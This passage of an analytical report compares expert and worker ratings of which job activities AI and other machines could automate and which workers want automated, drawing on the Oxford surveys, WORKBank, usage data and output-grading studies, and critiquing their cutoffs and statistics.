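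Another method can produce a much wider spread from the same database. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* reports that Frey and Osborne's scores for occupations run from 0.003 to 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.38. That is 38% of the length of their scale, while the rubric's standard deviation of 0.11 is less than 3% of the length of its scale. Frey and Osborne started with yes-or-no labels for whole occupations, which pushes scores apart, while the rubric averages scores, which pulls them together. Neither spread measures how unequal the effects of automation will be.

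### AI agents: WORKBank's experts, 2025

WORKBank's 52 experts rated most of the 844 computer tasks as well within the reach of AI agents. Shao and colleagues class about 75% of the tasks as high-capability. They don't state the cutoff, but it is probably an average rating of 3 or more out of 5. They class 56% of the tasks as high-desire, although only 46.1% average above 3 for desire for automation, so tasks at exactly 3 seem to count as high.

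The 75% applies only to work that people can do on a computer, and it is not comparable with the Oxford survey's average of 2.65. A rating of 3 on the five-step capability scale is also fairly modest, since an expert could give it to an agent that still needs plenty of help.

The Human Agency Scale rates how much human involvement a task needs, from H1 (fully automated) to H5 (the most human involvement). According to the experts, 16 of the 104 occupations are predominantly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders, travel agents, medical transcriptionists and bookkeeping clerks. Only mathematicians and aerospace engineers are predominantly H5. Many other occupations have most of their tasks around the middle of the scale.

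An occupation counts as "predominantly" H1 if H1 is the most common level among its tasks. With only about eight tasks per occupation, one could qualify with three tasks at H1 if no other level had more than two. The count of 16 therefore doesn't mean that the experts think AI agents could take over 16 occupations.

The experts' ratings also vary within a single field. They rated computer programmers' tasks mostly H1, but information technology project managers' tasks mostly H4. Shao and colleagues found that routine tasks with easily verified results tend to need less human involvement. The tasks that experts rated H5 stood out for requiring interpersonal communication and specialized knowledge.

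Shao and colleagues also averaged the experts' ratings by type of activity. Organizing and planning work was rated as needing the most human involvement, followed by training and teaching, and then by recruiting and promoting staff. These three averages cover only six, four and six tasks, so their exact order means little. But guiding and motivating subordinates, which covers 49 tasks, ranks sixth, which suggests that managerial work's high ranking is not due only to small samples.

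Workers generally chose higher levels of human involvement than experts did. They chose a higher level for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for 25.6%. The 26.9% agreement is not far above the 20% expected by chance if all five levels were equally common. One of the largest differences was for financial examiners, whose tasks workers most often rated H4 and experts most often rated H1.

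As in healthcare, the experts were sometimes less optimistic about automation than the workers. Aerospace engineers mostly chose H3 (an equal partnership) for their own tasks, while the experts chose H5, which means more human involvement. The experts may have known more about the limits of AI agents, or they may have overestimated the difficulty of a job they didn't do. The workers' question was also ambiguous, so their answers mix preferences with beliefs about the technology.

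### What stays the same and what language models change

Clerical work ranks high even when the raters, the question and the technology change. Office and administrative occupations rank second of 22 groups in the Oxford technical survey, and healthcare workers give their highest scores to data entry and billing. Credit and brokerage clerks score near the top on the machine-learning rubric, and WORKBank's experts rate bookkeeping and medical transcription as mostly H1. Gmyrek and colleagues also find that clerical occupations have the highest exposure to generative AI. This agreement is more persuasive than any single score because the surveys have different weaknesses.

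Managing and teaching people are rated low nearly as consistently. Coordinating and advising is rated lowest of the nine Oxford groups, education is rated lowest of the 22 occupational groups, and both kinds of work rank high for human involvement in WORKBank. In healthcare, both panels rate counseling at or near the bottom.

In 2019, programming was among the skills that most reduced an activity's automatability score, and computer and mathematical occupations averaged 2.42, below the overall mean. By 2025, experts thought agents could do most programming tasks with little or no help. Some of this difference may come from the surveys asking different questions, but language models that write code are a much simpler explanation.

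Physical work appears to have moved in the opposite direction, from the top of the Oxford table to very low scores for generative AI. This is mainly because the surveys defined automation differently. The Oxford experts could count any machine, whereas the Polish survey was about generative AI and WORKBank left out physical tasks. The newer ratings don't show that machines became less capable of physical work between 2019 and 2025, or that manual jobs are safe from automation.

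The evidence on creative work is mixed. Fine arts knowledge lowered scores in 2019, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that creative skills may no longer be much of an obstacle to automation now that AI generates text and images. But in WORKBank, thinking creatively ranks tenth among activity types for how much human involvement it needs, ahead of making decisions and solving problems.

The relationship of automatability ratings to pay and education has also changed. Duckworth and colleagues found that the best-paid and most educated occupations tended to be the least automatable. Scores from the 2018 rubric had almost no correlation with wages (−0.14). Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 study of language models found that higher-paid occupations were more exposed. Workers in highly exposed occupations, such as lawyers, are not necessarily easy to replace.

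Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB), which runs the Job-Futuromat, has repeatedly estimated the share of each occupation's tasks that machines could do. Dengler and Matthes's first report, *In kaum einem Beruf ist der Mensch vollständig ersetzbar*, found higher shares for unskilled and skilled jobs than for jobs that require more advanced qualifications. The gap was still large in 2019, when the share was about 59% for unskilled jobs and 26% for the most highly qualified ones, according to IAB's *Substituierbarkeitspotenziale nach Anforderungsniveau* (2021).

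*Folgen des technologischen Wandels für den Arbeitsmarkt* (Grienberger, Matthes and Paulus, 2024) found that by 2022, the strongest increases in the share of tasks that machines could do had shifted to IT and natural-science occupations, where the share had previously been low. The proportion of employees in occupations where machines could do at least 70% of the tasks rose from 34% to 38% between 2019 and 2022. The share for highly skilled jobs had not necessarily overtaken that for unskilled jobs. But it began growing faster before most people had used a chatbot, so language models cannot be the only reason that educated workers' tasks now look easier to automate.

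## Which activities people want automated, and how that compares with automatability

Record-keeping tends to rank high on both automatability and desire for automation, and mental health counseling ranks low on both. For many other activities, the two ratings differ. The Oxford healthcare survey and WORKBank therefore each sort activities into four groups, according to whether people want them automated and whether machines could do them.

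### What healthcare workers want

In Frühwirt and Duckworth's model, healthcare workers' desirability scores for 191 activities average 2.83 on a scale of 1 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

| Highest desirability | Score | Lowest desirability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain medical equipment or instruments | 3.74 | Examine mouth, teeth, gums, or related facial structures | 1.56 |
| Write reports or evaluations | 3.71 | Treat dental problems or diseases | 1.61 |
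| Instruct patients in the use of assistive equipment | 3.64 | Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement | 1.65 |
| Monitor clients to evaluate treatment progress | 3.64 | Supervise trainees | 1.70 |
| Move patients to or from treatment areas | 3.63 | Establish treatment goals | 1.80 |

About 81% of the activities score above 2.5, the cutoff between "undesirable" and "desirable". Frühwirt and Duckworth conclude that healthcare workers want "a surprisingly high proportion" of their activities fully automated. Only about a third of the activities reach 3, the score for "desirable", but most of the others above 2.5 come fairly close.

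The lowest scores are mostly for work that the survey's participants train for years to do. The two lowest-scoring activities are dental work, and the participants included dentists, orthodontists and oral surgeons. Administering anesthetics (1.86) and operating on patients (2.12) also score low. Doctors seem less attached to some of their other central tasks, since diagnosing medical conditions scores 2.87 and prescribing medications scores 2.73. These higher scores may be because doctors expect machines to diagnose well, or because the model pulled uncertain scores toward the average.

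Work involving patients does not always score low. Interviewing clients about their backgrounds and needs scores 3.52, close to cleaning equipment (3.53). This may well be because therapists see an intake interview as a form to fill in, but the model is also poor at distinguishing activities that the same occupations perform.

### What computer workers want

In WORKBank, 389 of the 844 tasks (46.1%) have an average desire rating above 3 on the scale of 1 to 5. Few tasks are near either end of the scale: 7.1% average 4 or more, and 6.2% average 2 or less. These are some of the tasks from the top and bottom 20 that Shao and colleagues list:

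| Occupation | Task | Average desire |
|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers | Schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Payroll clerks | Issue and record adjustments for earlier pay errors | 4.60 |
| Statisticians | Report results in graphs, charts and tables | 4.50 |
| Logistics analysts | Apply analytic methods to logistics operations | 4.33 |
| Accountants and auditors | Prepare, examine or analyze accounting records | 1.75 |
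| Graphic designers | Key information into a computer to create layouts | 1.67 |
| Librarians | Code, classify and catalog library materials | 1.67 |
| Editors | Write stories, articles, editorials or newsletters | 1.60 |
| Logistics analysts | Contact vendors about the availability of materials | 1.50 |

About half of the top 20 tasks involve keeping records, tracking data or backing up files. Half of the bottom 20 belong to four creative occupations: editors, graphic designers, video game designers, and producers and directors. Across arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks average above 3. Art directors who took part were open to using AI for repetitive parts of their workflow but not for making the content.

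The bottom list also includes tasks that sound clerical, such as cataloging books and keying in information for a layout. Data entry keyers want to automate keeping logs of their work (4.25). A designer keying in text may also be deciding how the page will look, so she may not experience it as data entry. Many of these averages come from very few ratings (a score of 1.67 could come from just three people), so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than any task's place on the list.

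Logistics analysts appear on both lists. They want help with the analysis, the more technical part of their job, but want to keep calling vendors themselves, a difference that an average for the whole occupation would not show.

### The Automatability-Desirability Matrix

Frühwirt and Duckworth's map, the Automatability-Desirability Matrix, plots each healthcare activity by two scores. Desirability comes from the healthcare workers' model, and automatability comes from the technical experts' model. The researchers give one example for each part of the map:

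| Part of the map | Example | Desirability | Automatability (technical experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted and automatable | Maintain medical equipment or instruments | 3.74 | 2.90 |
| Wanted but not automatable | Develop treatment plans for patients or clients | 3.58 | 1.72 |
| Automatable but unwanted | Operate on patients to treat conditions | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| Neither | Counsel clients on mental health or personal achievement | 1.65 | 1.38 |

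Frühwirt and Duckworth want policymakers and managers to use the map to plan automation together with staff. Hospitals could adopt technology for work in the first part, while researchers could concentrate on the second. The third part shows where staff may object to technology even if it works.

Similar activities can fall into different parts. "Develop medical treatment plans" counts as wanted and automatable (2.77 and 2.71), unlike the treatment-plan activity in the table. "Develop treatment plans that use non-medical therapies" counts as neither wanted nor automatable (2.00 and 2.18). Someone planning a hospital's software would struggle to act on these distinctions. The three activities probably differ because different occupations perform them, and the models use the characteristics of those occupations.

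### Why surgery counts as automatable

Surgery is in the "automatable but unwanted" part of the map only because the map uses the technical experts' scores for automatability. The experts gave surgery 3.05, which puts it in the top tenth of the 191 activities. Healthcare workers gave it 2.10, which puts it in the lowest fifth. If the map used healthcare workers' scores for both ratings, surgery would be in the same part as counseling.

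The healthcare workers' score has better support in this case, because their panel included surgeons, an occupation the technical experts did not rate.

The choice of panel changes the whole map, not just the position of surgery. Here are the approximate shares of activities in each part if both dividing lines are at 2.5:

| Part of the map | Using technical experts' automatability | Using healthcare workers' automatability |
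|---|---|---|
| Wanted and automatable | 58% | 5% |
| Wanted but not automatable | 23% | 76% |
| Automatable but unwanted | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 11% | 19% |

Only ten activities score above 2.5 for automatability in the healthcare workers' model, and workers want all ten automated. No activity is therefore both automatable and unwanted, the combination that should warn managers about resistance. With the experts' scores, about 15 activities fall into this category, most of them hands-on procedures such as administering anesthetics, treating dental problems and examining mouths. A model trained partly on factory work is least reliable for these activities.

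The healthcare workers' column depends partly on the cutoff, so it isn't simply the correct one. Their automatability scores all fall between 1.75 and 2.57, so a cutoff of 2.5 classifies nearly every activity as not automatable. A cutoff at their average of 2.26 would classify more activities as automatable, but surgery would still fall below it.

It is reasonable to ask technical experts what could be automated and workers what they want automated, but comparing their ratings only works if the experts considered the activities on the map. A safer map would include only activities that both panels rated directly, even if few remained.

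### WORKBank's four zones

Shao and colleagues combined workers' desire ratings with AI experts' ratings of what agents could do in early 2025. They gave the four parts of their map names that suggest what to do about each:

| Zone | Desire | Capability | Share of tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% | Scheduling appointments with clients (probably) |
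| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% | Preparing meeting agendas (probably) |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% | Monitoring budgets |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% | Writing creative content (possibly) |

The budget example comes from *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an article by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). The article also places agendas and creative writing in the two low-desire zones, without saying which belongs in which. An agenda is easy for a language model to draft, so it probably belongs in the "Red Light" zone. Creative writing is harder to place, because experts may disagree about whether an agent's story is good enough. Scheduling has the highest possible desire score and seems well within an agent's abilities.

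The share of tasks in each zone is close to what it would be if workers' desire for automation and experts' ratings of agents' capability were unrelated, so the zones don't seem to reflect natural groups of tasks. About 56% of tasks count as high-desire and 75% as high-capability. If the two were unrelated, about 42% of tasks would be in the "Green Light" zone, where both are high, and the actual share is 43.1%. Experts rate capability as high for 77% of the tasks workers want automated and 72% of the others.

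The capability ratings also go out of date as agents improve. Tasks then move from "R&D Opportunity" to "Green Light" and from "Low Priority" to "Red Light". If agents could do all 844 tasks and workers' wishes stayed the same, 56% of the tasks would be "Green Light" and 44% "Red Light". Those wishes may change too, especially once workers have used the technology.

*AI Exposure Scores* interprets the "Red Light" zone as work where technical exposure overstates how much automation will happen, because workers do not want these tasks automated. That is plausible where workers have a say in the decision, as when a freelance editor chooses her own software. But an employer who can save money by automating a "Red Light" task may do it anyway, so the zone is better evidence of likely conflict between workers and employers than of slow adoption.

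*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* uses similar color names, but it rates activities by workers' desire for automation and their desire for augmentation, with no rating of capability. A "red-light" activity there is one where workers want little or no AI involvement, whether or not an agent could do it. The paper links the questions in a set of AI tests to these activities. Activities where workers welcome both kinds of AI receive only 6% of the questions' total weight under the automation ranking, while "red-light" activities receive 27% to 29%. Developers who train models to do well on such tests may be making them better at work people would rather do themselves.

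### Where the lines are

WORKBank's two high-desire zones contain 471 tasks, or 55.8% of all tasks, but only 389 tasks (46.1%) have an average desire rating above 3. So 82 of the tasks counted as high-desire must have an average rating of 3 or less.

The simplest explanation is that Shao and colleagues counted a task as high-desire if its average rating was 3 or more. This requires 82 tasks, about one in ten, to average exactly 3.00. That is about the share to expect, because each average comes from seven or eight whole-number ratings and can take only a few values near the middle of the scale. A cutoff at the overall mean would give nearly the same result if the mean were just under 3.

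| Line for high desire | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 792 | 93.8% |
| 3 or more | 471 | 55.8% |
| Above 3 | 389 | 46.1% |
| 4 or more | 60 | 7.1% |

Changing the cutoff from "3 or more" to "above 3" can change which zone is largest. If 75% of the 82 tasks scoring exactly 3 are high-capability, as in WORKBank overall, the stricter cutoff would move about 61 of them from "Green Light" to "Red Light". "Green Light" would shrink from 43% of tasks to 36%, and "Red Light" would grow from 32% to 39%. "Red Light" would become the largest zone if at least 49 of the 82 tasks were high-capability.

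A rating of 3 means that a worker wants the task automated "moderately", so it is reasonable either to count a 3 as positive or to require a higher score. The paper's headline about positive attitudes counts only averages above 3, but its map apparently includes averages of exactly 3. *JobBench*, a test built from work that people want to delegate, also takes only occupations and duties that average above 3. A task that averages exactly 3 can therefore be in the "Green Light" zone and still not qualify for *JobBench*.

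The line for capability may be even more sensitive, because many tasks probably had only two or three expert ratings. The average of two whole-number ratings is always a whole number or a half, so many tasks may fall exactly on the line. Shao and colleagues could show how much this matters by publishing the zone shares under both rules.

Frühwirt and Duckworth don't state the cutoffs they used to separate high from low desirability and automatability. Their four examples fit a cutoff at the middle of the scale, 2.5, but they also fit cutoffs at the average scores, 2.83 for desirability and 2.54 for automatability. Raising the desirability cutoff from 2.5 to 2.83 would reduce the share of activities counted as ones people want automated from 81% to about 55%.

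The lines also mean different things on the two maps, because the surveys worded their answer options differently. The share of work that could be automated but that workers don't want automated is about 8% on the first map and 32% on the second, but this difference is not evidence that office workers resist automation four times as often as healthcare workers.

### Startups and the zones

Shao and colleagues also used their map to judge whether investors were supporting the automation workers want. They had a language model match 1,723 AI companies funded by Y Combinator, a startup investor, to the tasks their products served. Of these matches, 41.0% were in the "Red Light" or "Low Priority" zones, which the researchers call a critical mismatch.

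However, those two zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so startups choosing tasks at random would have landed in them slightly more often than the real ones did. This suggests that investment is largely unrelated to workers' wishes, not that it favors unwanted automation. Shao and colleagues found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. Stanford HAI misreports the 41% figure as a share of tasks, when it is a share of the matches between companies and tasks.

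Research papers were more concentrated in the R&D Opportunity zone, where workers want automation but agents are not capable enough. Most of this research concerned computer science and engineering. The three tasks with the most matching papers were all tasks done by computer scientists or programmers, so the researchers may have been working on problems close to their own jobs.

### How closely the two ratings go together

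The correlation between desirability and automatability is 0.29 in the healthcare survey and 0.17 in WORKBank. Both correlations are weak, since one rating accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other in the healthcare survey and about 3% in WORKBank.

The two figures also measure different relationships. WORKBank's map plots workers' ratings of desire against AI experts' ratings of capability. The healthcare study's correlation uses healthcare workers' scores for both desire and automatability, but its map takes automatability from technical experts, so the correlation doesn't describe how the points on that map are arranged.

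Frühwirt and Duckworth report that chance would produce such a correlation less than once in 10,000 times. That probability is correct only if the 191 activities are independent of each other. But the scores are predictions from two models that use the same 120 characteristics, and activities performed by similar occupations get similar predictions.

For example, "Teach life skills or strategies to clients or their families" and "Supervise workers providing client or patient services" both score 2.13 for automatability and 3.05 for desirability. The calculation counts them as two separate pieces of evidence for the same pattern, but the models may have produced both from the same few therapists' ratings. Adding a hundred more activities from the same occupations would make the result look even more certain without any new survey answers.

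A correlation of 0.29 needs about 46 independent observations to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The survey covered 19 occupations. If each occupation counts as one observation, chance would produce a correlation this large about 23% of the time. The number of independent observations is probably somewhere between 19 and 191, so the correlation is still some evidence, but much weaker than reported. The highlights of the 2021 journal version still describe the correlation as significant. Frühwirt and Duckworth could test its significance properly by using only the activities people rated and repeatedly resampling whole occupations.

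WORKBank has a milder form of this problem, because the same workers rated several tasks in each occupation. But its correlation of 0.17 uses actual averages, and would be significant with about 134 independent tasks. WORKBank has 844 tasks from 104 occupations, so the correlation is probably significant.

Noise also makes WORKBank's correlation look weaker than the real relationship. Dividing it by the square root of the two ratings' reliabilities gives a rough correction. With a reliability of 0.30 for desire and 0.70 for capability, the corrected correlation is

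0.17 ÷ √(0.30 × 0.70) = 0.37

If the reliability of the desire ratings is 0.60, the result is 0.26. Workers' wishes and experts' judgments may therefore be more closely related than they appear on the map, but still too weakly for a company to infer what its staff want automated from what machines can do.

### How much involvement workers want to keep

A worker may welcome AI in a task without wanting to hand all of it over. WORKBank's Human Agency Scale allows for this by rating human involvement in a task from H1 (none) to H5 (the most). Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9% and a lower one for 25.6%.

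Each task's level is the most common answer from a small group, so some disagreement in both directions is expected. If both groups wanted similar levels overall, random errors alone would tend to produce about as many differences in one direction as in the other. The surplus of 22 percentage points in one direction is therefore better evidence of a real gap than the 47.5% alone. The gap is often more than one step. Shao and colleagues report that workers preferred a level two steps above the experts' for 16.4% of tasks.

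In five of the ten occupations with the largest differences, including travel agents and medical transcriptionists, experts most often chose H1. H1 is the lowest level, so workers who disagreed could only choose more human involvement. In four of the five, workers most often chose H2, which still leaves the person with little to do. Those workers seem willing to hand over most of the work as long as they keep some part in it.

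Workers and experts differed most on power distributors and dispatchers, who control the flow of electricity through the grid. These workers most often chose H4, while experts most often chose H3. Public relations specialists and transportation planners most often chose H3, while experts most often chose H4 for those occupations.

In 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%), workers chose H3, an equal partnership, more often than any other level. This figure is a share of occupations, though Stanford HAI presents it as the share of respondents who wanted a partnership. An occupation can count toward the 45.2% even if most of its workers' ratings were for other levels.

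Editing was the only occupation whose workers most often chose H5, and four editing tasks are among the 20 that people least want automated. But one editor with more than ten years' experience already used AI to expand her emails and hoped to use it more for proofreading. Across all occupations, 23.1% of workers said they wanted AI systems with specific roles, such as checking the quality of laboratory data, and 23.0% wanted a general assistant. Only 16.5% mentioned leaving some part of their work entirely to AI.

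## Checking the ratings against what machines do

A machine that does an activity can prove a low automatability rating wrong. Performance tests measure how often a particular machine's work is good enough under conditions the testers choose. Records of use show that someone finds the machine worth using, but not that it does the whole activity or does it well.

These kinds of evidence often give different results. In the studies that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, AI raised productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled trials but by 15% to 30% in field experiments. *Who Counts as Exposed?* argues that researchers must show that their scores are valid rather than assume it, because nobody can observe exposure directly.

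### Where the Oxford model and its experts disagreed

Duckworth and colleagues took a first step by listing the 50 activities on which their model differed most from the experts' combined labels. They concede that it is difficult to confirm which is right. The activities that the model scored higher than the experts did were mostly dexterous physical work, exchanging information with a clear goal, and monitoring complex processes. Duckworth and colleagues thought that machines could do a fair part of this work if people simplified it first, so the model's higher scores may have been partly right.

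Outside evidence sometimes shows whether the experts' label or the model's score is more accurate. Duckworth and colleagues note that machines were already processing customers' bills and backing up electronic data. The experts had labeled both activities 4.0, but the model lowered both scores and rated bill processing as harder to automate than average. For "Care for animals", however, which the experts also labeled 4.0, the model's 2.94 seems closer to the truth.

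Duckworth and colleagues left six questions to later research, the first of which is whether the model gives high scores to activities that machines already do. They mention that routing mail and cutting fabric score high and are widely automated, but examples from the top of a list do not test this. A fair test would need a list of activities that machines were doing by 2018, drawn up by people who had not seen the scores, and a second list of activities that only people were doing. Researchers could then count how often an activity from the first list outscores one from the second, separately for the experts' labels and the model's predictions.

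The closest thing to such a test uses people's answers to an O*NET question about how automated their jobs are. According to Epoch AI, Frey and Osborne's scores and the machine-learning rubric's scores were both associated with increases in reported automation. But the scores were no longer informative once researchers accounted for simple facts about the job, such as whether equipment sets the pace. One study found that reported automation was flat or falling over time, possibly because workers' standards had shifted. For example, an accountant who has used spreadsheets for 20 years may no longer think of them as automation.

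### Wrong ratings and expired ratings

In the Oxford technical survey, research on organizations, online teaching and video game design scored near the bottom, and programming skill lowered an activity's score. By late 2026, programming had changed the most. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studied the company that develops the Claude language models. By August 2026, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The Oxford survey asked whether the technology exists, so evidence from one workplace is enough to answer it, even though an AI developer is not a typical workplace.

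EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on an analysis of 207,049 sessions. Data analysis takes up an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, but it made up 33.7% of their Claude sessions and 48.1% of their sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A rating of "not automatable" for research is clearly out of date, but we can't tell from usage data how much of the work beyond data analysis AI could do.

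Game design and teaching have also changed. Anthropic's June report on how people use Claude (2026) lists games among the products for which users leave the most decisions to the model, though many of these games are probably hobby projects. AI can do only part of a teacher's work. Anthropic's study of AI and the labor market gives the example that AI can grade homework but not manage a classroom.

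Duckworth and colleagues asked experts what existing technology could do, so a low rating was wrong only if a machine could already do the work at the time. The low scores for programming were probably right, because no language model could then build a working application, but they are now out of date. The model's score for bill processing was wrong when it was published, because machines for that work already existed.

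Epoch AI looked at customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting, four fields where early studies had found AI helping with the work or replacing some of it. The Oxford scores were high only for customer support. Another set of scores from before ChatGPT, based on AI's progress on standard tests, was high for all four. The second method was a better guide to what came next, but that doesn't mean it was more accurate about 2019.

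Rankings can reverse over a decade. The index in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) correlates negatively with three indices that predate language models, including Frey and Osborne's, so occupations that ranked high on the older indices tend to rank lower on the new one. *The atomic structure of work* compares scores from 2013, 2021 and 2023 for the same work activities and also reports a reversal. Some of the change reflects technical progress, and some reflects different definitions of exposure, such as how they treat physical work.

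Ratings of what AI agents can do may be outdated within a year. *JobBench*, the test built from duties that WORKBank's workers want to delegate, ran several generations of Claude with the same supporting software. Claude Opus 4, which came out in May 2025 as WORKBank's data collection ended, scored 21.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9% in the version of the test published a year later. WORKBank's capability ratings therefore describe agents that were less than half as successful at this work as Opus 4.7, and newer models have come out since.

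### Rating outputs instead of descriptions

The largest check so far had workers judge what AI produced instead of what they thought it could produce. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, prepared the material in four steps:

1. GPT-4 screened O*NET's 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
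2. GPT-5 wrote six realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to complete them.
3. GPT-5 also checked that a language model could complete each example by producing only text.
4. For each example used, five of 41 language models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote a response of up to 700 words.

Someone rating the task "Prepare budgets for approval" in this study might see one department's figures and five finished budgets, whereas in an ordinary survey they would have to imagine a budget.

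The evaluators came from Prolific, lived in the US and had worked in the occupation for at least six months. They first confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, then graded each response from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would view it. The researchers didn't tell the evaluators that AI had written the responses. After quality checks, the team discarded and replaced about 43% of the data it first collected. The published results cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 examples and 60,845 grades.

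| Grade | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Needs editing or redoing | 40.0% |
| 7 | Usable without edits, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable without edits, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
| 9 | Usable without edits, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

Mertens and colleagues count a score of 7 or higher as a success, and 60% of responses passed. Only about one in ten scored exactly 7, and half of all responses would still pass under a stricter standard of average quality.

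Success depended surprisingly little on how long a task takes a person. The researchers fitted this curve, where p is the probability of success:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

For a one-hour task, the right side is 1.02 − 0.27 × 1.78 = 0.54, which gives a success rate of 63%. The rate is 69% for a six-minute task and 57% for a ten-hour task. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had found a much steeper decline on software and research tasks, with a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, the MIT slope implies that it would succeed on about 53% of tasks ten times as long, while METR's slope implies only 34%. Mertens and colleagues think the difference may arise because METR's tasks tend to have a definite right answer.

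The 60% is an average over all 41 models, including small and old ones. To measure progress, the researchers looked only at the best models of each period. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, these models' success rate on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from 60% to 70%. Across tasks from five minutes to 24 hours, success rates rose by about eight to ten percentage points a year.

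The study also reports that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This sounds much faster than the rise in success rates because the curve is so flat that even a small rise in success corresponds to a huge increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates. If success rates keep rising at the same pace, the best models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. They regard this as a fast scenario, though the projection would be too low if progress has accelerated since August 2025, when the newest models in the study came out.

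### What an output shows and what it hides

Rating outputs removes the main weakness of both worker and expert panels. Workers don't need to know what AI can do, because they can see its work. A nurse who has never used a chatbot can still recognize a poor discharge summary. Technical experts, who may not know what a good discharge summary looks like, aren't needed. The evaluators also share a definition of success, whereas people rating a description have to decide for themselves how good the work must be. Not mentioning AI probably reduces the influence of enthusiasm and distrust, although some evaluators must have guessed that AI was involved.

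The grades are still opinions. Each example has only about five, one per response, so almost every response must have been graded by a single person. The study therefore can't show how often a second worker would have agreed. An evaluator reading a fluent report may also miss an invented figure that would cause trouble later.

The examples leave out much of what makes work difficult. Each contains all the necessary information, but at work an employee may spend most of her time finding it. The examples also didn't require opening files, using software or asking a client follow-up questions. GPT-5 kept only examples that a language model could complete. The 60% is a success rate on self-contained writing tasks, so it doesn't mean AI can do 60% of people's work.

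Even for those tasks, a 60% success rate isn't full automation, because an employer doesn't know in advance which four responses out of ten will need work, so someone has to read them all. The tasks therefore rate a 3 on the Oxford scale (a person is still needed) rather than a 4. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

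The Oxford technical survey and the MIT study both report averages for the same 22 occupational groups, and the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.6. This is weaker support for the 2019 ratings than it seems, because the two studies measured different parts of the jobs. Production work scored high in the Oxford survey largely because machines can run factories. In the MIT study, the success rate on its text-based tasks was 67.9%, but those tasks may be easier than lawyers' tasks, which had a success rate of 49.8%. Education is more informative because it has plenty of text-based tasks. It had the lowest Oxford score of all the groups, far below office work, but its success rate in the MIT study was 61.0%, almost as high as office work's 63.9%.

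Some tests better reflect how messy real work is. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, lists seven tests that cover professional work. In GDPval, experts compare AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. AutomationBench gives agents 600 business workflows in 47 simulated apps, includes deliberately misleading records, and checks whether everything ends up in the right state.

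The results of a performance test depend on its design, just as ratings depend on their wording. *JobBench* gives agents an average of four files per task, some of which contradict each other, and awards points for a line of reasoning only if every step is correct. That helps explain why Claude Opus 4.7 got less than half of the points, while scores on GDPval were already above 70%. *JobBench* also dropped any task on which the agents it tried, taken together, had failed more than a tenth of the scoring criteria, so it excludes duties that AI could not do at all at the time.

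### Ratings and use at work

Anthropic's labor market study compared the exposure labels from *GPTs are GPTs* with what people used Claude for. About 68% of use was for tasks labeled as feasible with a language model alone, and 29% was for tasks labeled as needing added software. Only 3% was for tasks labeled as not exposed.

This is good evidence that the labels rarely miss tasks that people go on to do with AI. It can't show whether a task is wrongly labeled as exposed, because people may have other reasons for not using Claude. For example, authorizing drug refills is labeled as fully exposed. Anthropic had not observed Claude doing this but still considers the label correct, and mentions legal constraints and the need for human verification among the things that can delay adoption.

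In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks are labeled feasible, but Claude covered only 33%. The gap is partly due to Anthropic giving half weight to tasks in which Claude assists a person. If people used Claude for every computing task, but only as an assistant, coverage would be just 50%. The data also omit other companies' models.

Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. This fits what WORKBank's experts thought in early 2025, that agents could handle most programming tasks alone.

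High use does not prove that the work was good. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) began to measure how successful Claude is, but it relied on Claude's own answers about anonymized transcripts. A model that fails to detect its mistakes while working may also fail to detect them afterwards.

Anthropic also launched a survey of its users in April 2026, in which about 9,700 people estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates tended to be higher in occupations with more observed use and in those with more tasks labeled as exposed. On average, the estimates fell between the two measures. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year of work. Estimates were higher among people who delegated whole tasks to Claude.

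The respondents are far from typical, because about 30% work in computing, compared with 4% of US employees. But the survey also asked what share AI would be able to do in 12 months, and nearly six in ten chose a higher range than they had for today. If Anthropic asks the same people the same questions in 2027, it can check their forecasts as well as their ratings.

### Do people use AI for the tasks they want automated?

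Shao and colleagues compared WORKBank's desire ratings with use of Claude.ai in December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. They conclude that use reflects early adopters and certain types of jobs more than it reflects demand, and that surveys can uncover needs that don't yet appear in usage records.

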